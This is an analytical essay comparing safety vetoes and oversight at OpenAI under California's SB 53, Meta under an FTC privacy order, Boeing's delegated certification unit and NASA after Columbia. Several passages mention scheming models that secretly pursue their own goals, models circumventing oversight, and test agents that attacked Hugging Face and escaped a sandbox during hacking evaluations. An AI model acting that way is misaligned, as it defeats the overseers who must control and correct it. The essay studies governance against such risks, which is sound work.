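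The new framework refers readers to Appendix B of the old one for "additional detail" on deployment decisions. A court might therefore treat Appendix B as part of the official framework, but this would do little to help California, because Appendix B lets the chief executive decide without the advisory group. An executive who ignored the group would usually be following the rules.

The change on internal deployment is more serious. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and mentions models that circumvent oversight as one example. OpenAI's framework now covers only that example, and only "in some cases". Under the framework, a model "may be approved" for internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not specify who approves it. An employee who thought a model was too dangerous for colleagues to use could not find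 out from the framework whom to persuade.

The old and new frameworks differ less on outside testing than the coalition suggests. The coalition contrasted the word "may" in the new framework with a duty to work with third parties in the old one, but that duty applied only if OpenAI thought a model warranted deeper testing and found the testing feasible. Neither framework gave outside testers a right to examine anything.

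OpenAI's new framework, the official one under SB 53, leaves out a firmer commitment to halt development. The old framework describes critical cyber capabilities in almost the same words that the new one uses for its top tier for cyberattacks, but only the old one requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified safeguards. So when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it was applying a rule that its official framework did not include. If OpenAI had carried on, that omission would have weakened California's case for a fine.

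In other respects the new framework is broader, since it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the old one does not track as separate categories, and sets a far lower threshold for harm. OpenAI can also defend having two documents, because it would probably adopt fewer internal safety rules if every one exposed it to penalties. A demanding voluntary policy alongside a modest official one is better than the modest one alone. But this defense implies that the threat of fines discourages OpenAI from putting its stricter rules where the state can enforce them.

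OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will show how strong that effect is. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. A safety officer could point to missing documentation as a reason to stop a run. Whether California could do the same depends on which document OpenAI puts the rule in.

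### The Midas Project's accusation

OpenAI had already faced criticism over a specific commitment. In February 2026, before the new framework existed, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI needed for a model with high cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that it needed extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

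The Preparedness Framework is ambiguous about whether its safeguards are required only for models capable of long-range autonomy. Its table mentions long-range autonomy in the risk column but not in the safeguards column, which requires protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's reply to the accusation relied partly on the judgment of a group whose members its leadership appoints. The new framework, published three months later, does not contain the disputed rule, but there is no evidence that the accusation was the reason.

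In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's new framework sorts risks into three tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning them a tier in any category. It had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

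OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the new framework explained how its practices aligned with regulation. But OpenAI designated the new document as the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, so the document does more than explain its practices.

The accusation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI's framework states that the company "currently" estimates how severe and likely this risk is, and that it documents its assessment results in the report SB 53 requires for each new model. The act requires the report to summarize those results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it appears to have departed from its framework.

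OpenAI can defend itself by pointing to the framework's qualifications. It promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". The accusation is weaker on manipulation, because the company wrote that its approach was at an early stage. On cyberattacks, the accusation is little more than a formality, because the company had already published a critical rating for Astra that matches the top tier.

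Even if Midas is right about all three releases, the fines would total at most $3 million, assuming a court counted each release as one violation. None of the claims Forlini describes concerns the framework's section on internal responsibility, which is so general that it would be hard to violate.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could test SB 53 if it relies on that law. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. SB 53 gives him little basis for challenging a culture, so to use it he would need to identify a specific false statement, a missing report, or a departure from the company's framework.

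### How the frameworks score on governance

Other developers also leave themselves discretion, as OpenAI does. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they quoted the relevant passages and explained the score.

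Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The median for governance was 20 percent. A company that matched its best competitor on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, which is 55 points above the median and the widest such gap in the four areas the researchers examined. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed. If so, technical difficulty is a weaker excuse for low governance scores.

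The companies scored lowest on the criteria closest to a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that companies hedged important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say or a right to veto.

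These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from their practice. They also acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. They took their ideal from an existing framework, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. The framework's lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the paper. The results are dated because Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and OpenAI published its new framework in May.

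A high score would not necessarily mean that anyone could stop a release. OpenAI's Appendix B clearly gives the chief executive the final say. But SB 53 does address one problem the researchers identified: some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, which made it difficult to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. California now requires companies to publish a justification for every material change, so an employee or journalist can at least compare a company's reasons with what it did.

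### A board for internal deployment

A legislature that wanted more than disclosure could start with *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, which is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The paper focuses on internal deployment because the most capable models will exist inside their developers first, and some may never be released. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, was a co-author.

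The report focuses mainly on two dangers. A company might automate AI research with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, and the model could gain access to more resources unnoticed. Or a company's internal systems might improve so quickly that the company gained enough power to threaten democratic institutions before governments knew. Neither danger depends on a public release, so a committee that reviews only launches would miss both.

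Stix and colleagues propose two bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. Before using a model internally, the company would test it for scheming, decide which staff could use it and under what conditions, and share a report on its abilities and safeguards with cleared employees and relevant government agencies.

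The authors addressed these recommendations to companies and took no position on whether governments should impose them. They also looked at laws on hazardous research that never reaches a customer. Rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, for example, include risk assessments and limits on access during development. These rules weaken the objection that a company's work on its own premises is its own business, although AI developers change their models far more often than laboratories change the pathogens they keep.

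A law requiring the board would have to settle matters that SB 53 leaves to the company. It would have to give the board the power to reject executives' plans and protect its members from dismissal by those executives. It would also have to define internal deployment carefully. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with extensive internal use separately, without defining "extensive". OpenAI now distinguishes a research stage, in which it trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a board with authority only over internal deployment could not have stopped them.

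A board could not approve every test at a company that runs thousands, so a law could require its approval only for a few events, such as the first wide use of a new model by staff, or the restart of a test after a model has escaped its sandbox. The restart rule would have applied to OpenAI on July 7, when it resumed its hacking evaluations.

California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The legislature could require each summary to list any objection from the company's safety staff that management overruled. This would add the reporting duty from Braithwaite's scheme without giving any official the job of approving models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so companies would have less reason to fear for their trade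 secrets, but the public would not learn how often management overruled safety staff.

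## The privacy committee the US government required at Facebook

Since 2020, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order has required Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) to review every new product for privacy risks before launch. The order also requires a privacy committee of independent directors and makes it harder for the chief executive to dismiss the staff responsible for privacy. It regulates a company's internal governance more than California's SB 53 does, but it gives nobody at Facebook an express right to stop a launch. In 2023 the FTC proposed banning launches until an outside assessor allowed them to resume, and Meta replied that the agency had no power to impose the ban.

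### A second settlement after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's first privacy settlement with the FTC, in 2012, required a privacy program and an assessment by an outside firm every two years. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, partly by letting app developers collect information that users had chosen to share only with friends. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that the outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had been evaluating Facebook's privacy policies while this went on.

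In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new order. It neither admitted nor denied the accusations (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief*, 2019). In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (2019), the three commissioners who supported the settlement, Simons, Phillips and Wilson, put the penalty at about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its 2018 profit.

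They doubted that a court would have ordered any change to Facebook's governance, because the FTC could not prove that the existing board structure was illegal. The FTC therefore needed Facebook's agreement, and in return it gave up all claims over breaches of the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including claims against Facebook's officers and directors. Chopra objected that the majority had cited no sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, to justify protecting him. OpenAI later made a similar bargain with the two attorneys general.

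### What the order put in place

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) set up three checks on management, with these rules on who holds each post:

| | Who appoints them | Who can remove them | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy committee | The board, but only on the recommendation of a nominating committee of independent directors | The board, on the same committee's recommendation; shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a director for good-faith work on the privacy committee | Meets at least four times a year and hears from management and the assessor |
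| Compliance officers | The company, with the privacy committee's approval | The company, but only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees | Run the privacy program, report every quarter and certify compliance |
| Outside assessor | The company, with the approval of the privacy committee and the FTC | The company, but only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees | Tests the program every two years and meets the committee quarterly without management |

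Before Facebook introduces or changes any product, service or practice that uses personal data, it must assess the privacy risks and the safeguards against them. If a risk is material, as it may be with a product for children or one that uses health data, staff must also write a report. The report lists any known safeguards that Facebook decided not to use and the reason for each decision. Every quarter the compliance officers send these reports to the chief executive and the assessor, along with a list of all privacy decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy.

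Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the program complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company knows of no material breach it has not corrected or disclosed. According to Simons and colleagues, a false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. After certifying, Zuckerberg would also find it hard to claim that he was not responsible for privacy. He does not have to read the reviews, because he may rely on summaries of them, his own knowledge and his staff's certificates.

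The assessor has strong rights to information. Facebook must give it everything relevant that is not legally privileged. The assessor may not base its findings mainly on what management tells it, or withhold its documents from the FTC by calling them trade secrets. Apollo Research has weaker rights at OpenAI, which can withhold material to protect its intellectual property.

### Whether anyone could stop a launch

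The order gives none of these people the power to veto a launch. The privacy committee receives briefings, questions the assessor and protects the compliance officers' jobs, but in Chopra's words it has "no authority to veto any management decision".

The FTC's publicity made the committee sound stronger than it is under the order. The FTC claimed in a press release that the committee would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting privacy, and promised in a fact sheet that it would "review all material privacy issues and decisions". The order entitles the committee to briefings on the privacy program and on material risks, so management could comply by describing a risky product at a quarterly meeting after launching it.

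The compliance officers have more influence over timing. Launching without a privacy review would breach the order, so an officer can insist that a product team wait until the review is finished. An officer could also refuse to sign the quarterly certificate, which would alert the FTC. Once the review is finished, an officer who still objects has to argue that Facebook's safeguards don't meet the order's requirement to "control for" the risks. The order doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

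One clause of the order, read literally, seems to let Facebook launch a product that the reviewers rejected, as long as it records the rejection. The company must record the outcome of the review for each reviewed product that it "ultimately implemented", and the order lists "rejected" among the possible outcomes. The assessor would receive that record within months. This is close to John Braithwaite's duty to report overrides, except that the FTC has to ask for the record.

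Facebook could give its reviewers a veto under its own rules, but it could also withdraw the veto, because the order does not mention one.

Chopra compared the arrangement to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them. He gave the example of Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. Facebook would have to document the risks of combining people's data across the three services, but he thought neither the committee nor the assessor could stop the plan if the company justified it adequately.

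### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent of shareholder votes in 2019, so the two-thirds rule prevents him from removing a privacy committee member by himself as retaliation for the member doing their job. He would need support from other shareholders with roughly another 7 percent of the votes.

Chopra thought this protection did little, because shareholders rarely remove directors in the middle of a term. If an independent director annoys Zuckerberg, he can wait until the next annual election and vote against keeping them. He also has enough votes to decide who sits on the nominating committee, which chooses the privacy committee's members.

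Simons and colleagues answered that the order "significantly diminishes Mr. Zuckerberg's power", which they said no other government agency in the world had managed to do. They argued that Zuckerberg could no longer make privacy decisions alone, because business units, compliance officers and the committee now shared responsibility for them. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a court to remove him as chief executive or take away much of his voting power.

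Sharing responsibility for a decision is different from sharing the right to make it, and the order's text supports Chopra on that point. Zuckerberg can still release a product that his reviewers dislike. The majority's better argument is that he can no longer do so without a written record of the risks, which an outsider will read and for which he may have to answer personally. This could stop an executive who fears a second penalty larger than $5 billion, but not one who expects the product to earn more than the fine.

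### The assessor's first report

Protiviti, the consulting firm that became the assessor, delivered its first report in July 2021, covering the program's first six months. Protiviti found the "key foundational elements" of an effective program in place but concluded that Facebook still had substantial work to do. In May 2023 the FTC used the report in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, a formal demand that Meta explain why the agency should not tighten the existing order. The FTC alleged there that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. FTC (2023), the agency's announcement, described the deficiencies as a substantial risk to the public.

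The published version blacks out nearly all of Protiviti's findings, including the section on product reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers had missed dangerous features or had merely filled in forms badly. Many new compliance programs have gaps after six months. But Protiviti did find the gaps in Facebook's program, and the order required Facebook to send Protiviti's report to the FTC. The agency then took 22 months to act publicly.

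The FTC also accused Meta of two deceptions. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. And some app developers had continued to receive data about people who had not used their apps for 90 days, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to end that access. According to ZwillGen, Meta replied that it had found and fixed the errors itself and had voluntarily told the FTC.

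These two cases provide little evidence about the committee. The Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019, before the order took effect, and the data sharing ended in mid-2020, months before Facebook's deadline for setting up the new program. Protiviti's report is better evidence, though it covers only the program's beginning.

### A proposed ban on launches

The FTC's main proposal in 2023 was to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18. The agency also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, called this "an extraordinary provision" that would give the assessor control over all new launches.

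This veto would in some respects have been the strongest in any of the cases so far. It would have covered every product, and Zuckerberg could not have overridden it. Its holder would have been an outsider with wide access to information, whom Meta could have dismissed only with the privacy committee's agreement.

But the ban would depend on the condition of the whole program rather than on the danger of a particular product. A material gap in employee training could hold up a harmless change to Instagram. If the program had no gaps, the assessor could not use the ban to stop a harmful product that had gone through the proper review. The threat of a ban would push Meta to repair its program quickly, but it would also put the assessor under strong pressure to declare each gap immaterial.

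Whether the FTC could impose the proposed ban was uncertain from the start. Bedoya (2023) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the agency's power to modify an order was limited, and that this question was separate from what he would support as policy. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the proposal a "political stunt" (JD Supra, 2023).

In its formal response, Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement without the company's consent (Meta, 2024). It claimed that in more than 85 years the agency had never used this power to add material new obligations to a consent order over a company's objection. Meta also argued that a six-month assessment could not show that the program was ineffective, and that the FTC was mistaking individual gaps for failure of the whole program.

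Meta supported its case with the FTC's defense of the 2019 settlement. The commission's majority had said it won terms that no court would have imposed. Meta argued that those terms therefore rested only on its agreement, and that the FTC could not make them tougher by itself. If that argument succeeds, regulators who negotiate internal changes at a company should ask for a real veto at the outset, because they may be unable to add one later.

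The launch ban was still a proposal when Meta filed its response on April 1, 2024. The FTC has to issue a final order to make the ban binding, and Meta could then challenge that order in an appeals court. Andrew Ferguson has since replaced Lina Khan as FTC chair, and he may not want to pursue her proposal. Unless the FTC finalizes the ban, Meta remains under the 2020 terms, which run until at least April 2040.

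### What the reviews may have changed

The best argument for the order is that a review can change a product without stopping it. A team that has to explain why it needs people's locations may decide to collect less data, and reviewers can approve a product on condition that the team adds a safeguard. OpenAI's safety committee seems to have had a similar effect when it delayed models by asking for more information. Meta's quarterly lists of decisions should show how often reviewers altered or rejected products, but the lists go to the chief executive, the assessor and, on request, the FTC, so the public cannot count these cases.

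Some of the order's other terms are easier to judge because they do not depend on an insider's willingness to object. For example, Facebook may not target advertisements using phone numbers that people provided for account security. It also may not let money influence how it punishes app developers who break its rules. Internal documents had shown that it let developers who spent enough on advertising collect excessive data but cut off those who spent less. This second rule resembles the mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors, but an assessor can check it because it covers a routine decision that leaves written records.

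### When software does the review

The order requires a privacy review but does not require a person to do it. In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complicated ones.

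Automation could improve the process, because a company that constantly changes its products needs far more reviews than experts can do well. Software might apply the rules more consistently while people concentrate on the difficult cases. But a questionnaire contains only what the product team thinks to mention. A human reviewer can notice an evasive answer and ask to see the product, and may have been the only person with a reason to do so.

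Meta could make this change and still certify that it reviews every product before launch. The privacy committee must receive an updated description of the program at least once a year, and the assessor must test any safeguard that Meta revises. Either could complain that the new reviews were too shallow. But the order does not require the committee's consent to a change in how Meta conducts its reviews, so the directors could not stop Meta from weakening them, even though they can protect the job of the officer in charge.

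## Engineers with stop authority at Boeing and NASA

Meta's reviewers can delay a product until they have assessed it, but the government's order gives them no right to reject it. More than a thousand Boeing employees do have the right to refuse approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates its power to approve aircraft to them, while Boeing pays and manages them. After NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, it moved control of technical requirements from the shuttle program's managers to a separate engineering office.

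### How the FAA lends its authority

The FAA must certify every American-built airliner but has too few engineers to check every part of a design itself. Congress first let it delegate some of this work in the 1920s. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA delegates to whole companies, and it authorized Boeing in 2009. Two investigations describe how this works: the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, and the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered.

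1. Boeing, as the applicant, has to show that a new airplane meets the FAA's safety rules.
2. The FAA divides the certification into tasks, keeps some and delegates the rest. It is supposed to keep whatever is new or critical to safety.
3. For the delegated tasks, members of a special unit at Boeing check designs, witness tests and decide whether the airplane complies. A member who is not satisfied can withhold approval.
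4. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate if the airplane meets its standards.

A unit member who makes such a decision is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give members enough authority to do the work and keep its other business from interfering. On paper, this gives a veto to people who understand the product and see the design early. The FAA can overrule their decisions, but Boeing's executives are not supposed to.

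The rules on appointment are much weaker. Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system Boeing chose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the agency's specialists. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they failed to decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check was gone.

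The FAA's own office for Boeing had only 42 to 45 employees, about 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 unit members, or more than 60 per engineer. The FAA also delegated more of the work over time. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 tasks in certifying the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet. By November 2016, four months before it certified the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

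Delegation is defensible. Aviation authorities around the world let manufacturers do some of the checking because a manufacturer's engineers know its product better than any official can. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to going "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and an agency that outmatched would not necessarily catch more by doing all the checking itself. But unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors, who had jobs to protect, objected in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They said it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company to rule correctly against its own financial interest every time.

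### What Boeing's own survey measured

Boeing surveyed its unit in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House investigators. More than 520 members took part, roughly a third of the unit if it already had about 1,500. Of those who answered, 39 percent (about 200 people) reported undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it.

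The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe the main figure inconsistently. They write in one passage that respondents "perceived potential" undue pressure, and in another that respondents believed they had experienced it. A summary of findings leaves out the word "responded", so the figure seems to cover everyone in the unit. The first wording is the safest to rely on. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to answer and those who feared the consequences less likely, but there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

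The survey also cannot show that pressure changed a decision. Members blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role as the FAA's representatives and Boeing's own specialists. Much of this is ordinary at work and can arise without any manager making a threat, but it still makes a veto harder to use. Someone who has to decide on a test report by Friday, and who also helped design the test, will find it easier to approve than to refuse.

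Engineers elsewhere in the industry had the same conflict. A Senate Commerce Committee document on aviation whistleblowers describes an engineer named Kucera who had to test GE engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

Boeing's leaders did not treat the survey as a warning. Two former heads of the MAX program told House investigators that they had known about it, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure, but understanding the process does little to help the 29 percent who were afraid to use it.

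### Knowing about a danger without reporting it

Two MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A major cause was MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA had at first kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for its own staff, then delegated it to Boeing.

Members of Boeing's unit knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not:

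- In 2013 a member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new might bring more certification work and more pilot training.
- Early in the program, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Several members knew of this between 2015 and 2018.
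- In 2016 a member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, because a test pilot had just had trouble with it. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation".
- Another member asked what MCAS would do if it received false data from a sensor, and colleagues largely dismissed the question.

Boeing disputes the first of these. Its lawyers wrote that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. House investigators replied that the same record limits the name to internal use.

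No member in these cases refused an approval and was overruled. The members saw their job as checking the design against the rules, and no rule required them to report a worrying test result. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with FAA regulations. A bolder member might have rejected the hazard assessment, because the ten-second result undercut Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots react. But a member whose veto covers only compliance has little basis for using it when the rules have missed the danger. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better off in this respect, since it may halt a release that has met every threshold in the company's framework.

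The veto was also vulnerable to senior managers at the FAA. House investigators found that these managers had twice sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over protecting the 787 from lightning. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, an employee said of the industry that "they just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered the survey, so its percentages may not represent the whole staff. An engineer's independence from the company is less useful if the company's allies at the regulator can reverse a refusal.

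The unit had no authority over how fast Boeing built airplanes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory and a retired Navy captain, asked the head of the 737 program to shut down the production line temporarily because exhausted workers were skipping established procedures. Pierson was senior and well informed, but he had no power to order a shutdown himself. He waited more than five weeks for a meeting. By his account, when he said there that the military would stop in such conditions, the program head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired early. Nobody has shown that the problems he saw contributed to either crash.

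### Reforms after the crashes

The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible undue pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of 2020. The act required the FAA to make manufacturers run formal safety management systems, with a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. It also called for the expert panel and for more attention to how pilots actually behave.

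Boeing made its own changes. In 2019 it placed all its engineers under the chief engineer and opened an internal portal for reporting concerns. In 2021 it separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members.

During its year-long review, the panel conducted more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and made 53 recommendations. It concluded that the reorganization had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with members or retaliate against them. But managers could still punish members through their salaries and their furlough ranking, which determines whom the company sends home first when work is short.

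Several of the panel's findings show how little a new organization chart can change:

- Some engineers in the unit had almost no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure.
- A member's ordinary company supervisor, who influenced pay and promotion, took part in the yearly audit of the member's work for the FAA.
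- A manager could end up investigating a safety complaint from within his or her own chain of command. Employees distrusted the anonymity of the reporting portal and mostly preferred to tell their managers, who did not always pass the report on.
- Some members reported that their leaders behaved differently after they had raised concerns, or that they received new assignments they had not asked for.
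- FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members, and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting them.

ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, a reposted newspaper article, also reports that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after speaking up. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibited retaliation. Both accounts could be true, because a supervisor can give somebody a slightly worse review despite such a policy, and the employee would have great trouble proving why.

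Separating the unit from the designers also made some members and designers reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated conversation could look like interference. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that members may still teach and advise. A reviewer who never talks to the designers may be safe from pressure but may not learn about a problem until it is expensive to fix.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA lacked vital facts because unit members told it too little. The panel, however, found that FAA staff were asking members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and problems with airplanes already in service, and recommended that the FAA stop. A member who acts as a general informant is likely to lose colleagues' trust and learn less. But a narrow duty to report kept knowledge of the ten-second test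 inside Boeing. The best compromise is probably to give members a protected right to report any safety concern to the FAA, without obliging them to answer every question it asks.

In September 2024 the FAA announced that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one to completion (the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)). The tracking gives Boeing a reason to follow through, but seven of the recommendations were for the FAA alone, and it has to check its own progress on those.

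### Who may waive a rule at NASA

At NASA, managers responsible for flying on time could waive their own safety requirements. The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, after insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's management and culture as much as the foam. The board said it had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, because an earlier commission had criticized the "silent safety" system behind the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Instead, it found overconfident managers who relied on cumbersome regulations and neglected the fundamentals of safety.

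A waiver is permission to fly a vehicle that does not meet a requirement. Any complicated machine needs some waivers, and most are harmless. But a manager who needs a waiver to keep to the launch date is badly placed to judge whether it is harmless. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in Warwick's report on the findings.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003, reproduced by Spaceflight Now) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and would be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also run the hazard reporting systems, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the shuttle program would not control its budget.

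Whoever defines what counts as an anomaly determines whether a problem gets any attention. Foam had struck shuttles before, and each safe landing made it easier to treat the strikes as routine. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgment in June 2026, when they advised that the hacking evaluation could continue. If that decision had belonged to a separate office, the people running the evaluation would have had to convince it that nothing unusual was happening.

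NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle program's chain of command. The Return to Flight Task Group, which assessed whether NASA had carried out the recommendations, judged that this arrangement met their intent and provided a check on waiver approvals (SpaceRef). NASA revised the arrangement within a few years, so the group's approval applies only to the first version.

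The agency also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, where engineers could get a second opinion. According to NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight, the center drew on specialists from across the country and carried out independent tests, analysis and reviews. OpenAI's committee has no such staff. An engineer who has to rule on a waiver can ask the center to repeat an analysis, rather than having to either trust the program's figures or refuse the waiver without any figures.

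### A borrowed power and a separate one

The board's proposal and the unit at Boeing differ on all five features.

| | Boeing's unit during the MAX certification | NASA's authority as the board proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | About 1,500 company employees | A separate engineering authority |
| Scope | Whether delegated parts of a design meet the FAA's rules | Technical standards, waivers, launch readiness and what counts as an anomaly |
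| Override | FAA managers | Nobody in the shuttle program |
| Appointment and pay | Boeing chose and paid the members | Headquarters funds the authority directly |
| Information | Close to the design, but with limited access to the FAA | Its own hazard analysis and reporting systems |

The most important difference may be scope. A unit member at Boeing applied rules written by the FAA and could not add one when a test revealed a new danger. NASA's authority was to control both the requirements and the exceptions to them, so an engineer who found a gap could close it. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say, subject to the board, over changes to the framework and over whether to accept the remaining risk, which resembles the arrangement the Columbia investigators found at NASA.

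The unit at Boeing had the stronger legal position because its members acted for the government. This did not help them much, because they answered to Boeing's managers every day and the company's internal procedures made it hard for them to raise concerns directly with the FAA. The FAA could give the unit formal authority but had too few people to back up its real authority.

NASA's status as a public agency explains little by itself. NASA lost two crews while its managers worried about schedules and budgets, and the FAA managers who sided with Boeing were also public servants. NASA changed its system so that the engineers ruling on a waiver no longer worked for the person who wanted it. They still worked for an agency that wanted to launch, though, and no separation inside the agency prevents an administrator under pressure from Congress or the White House from pressuring a chief engineer.

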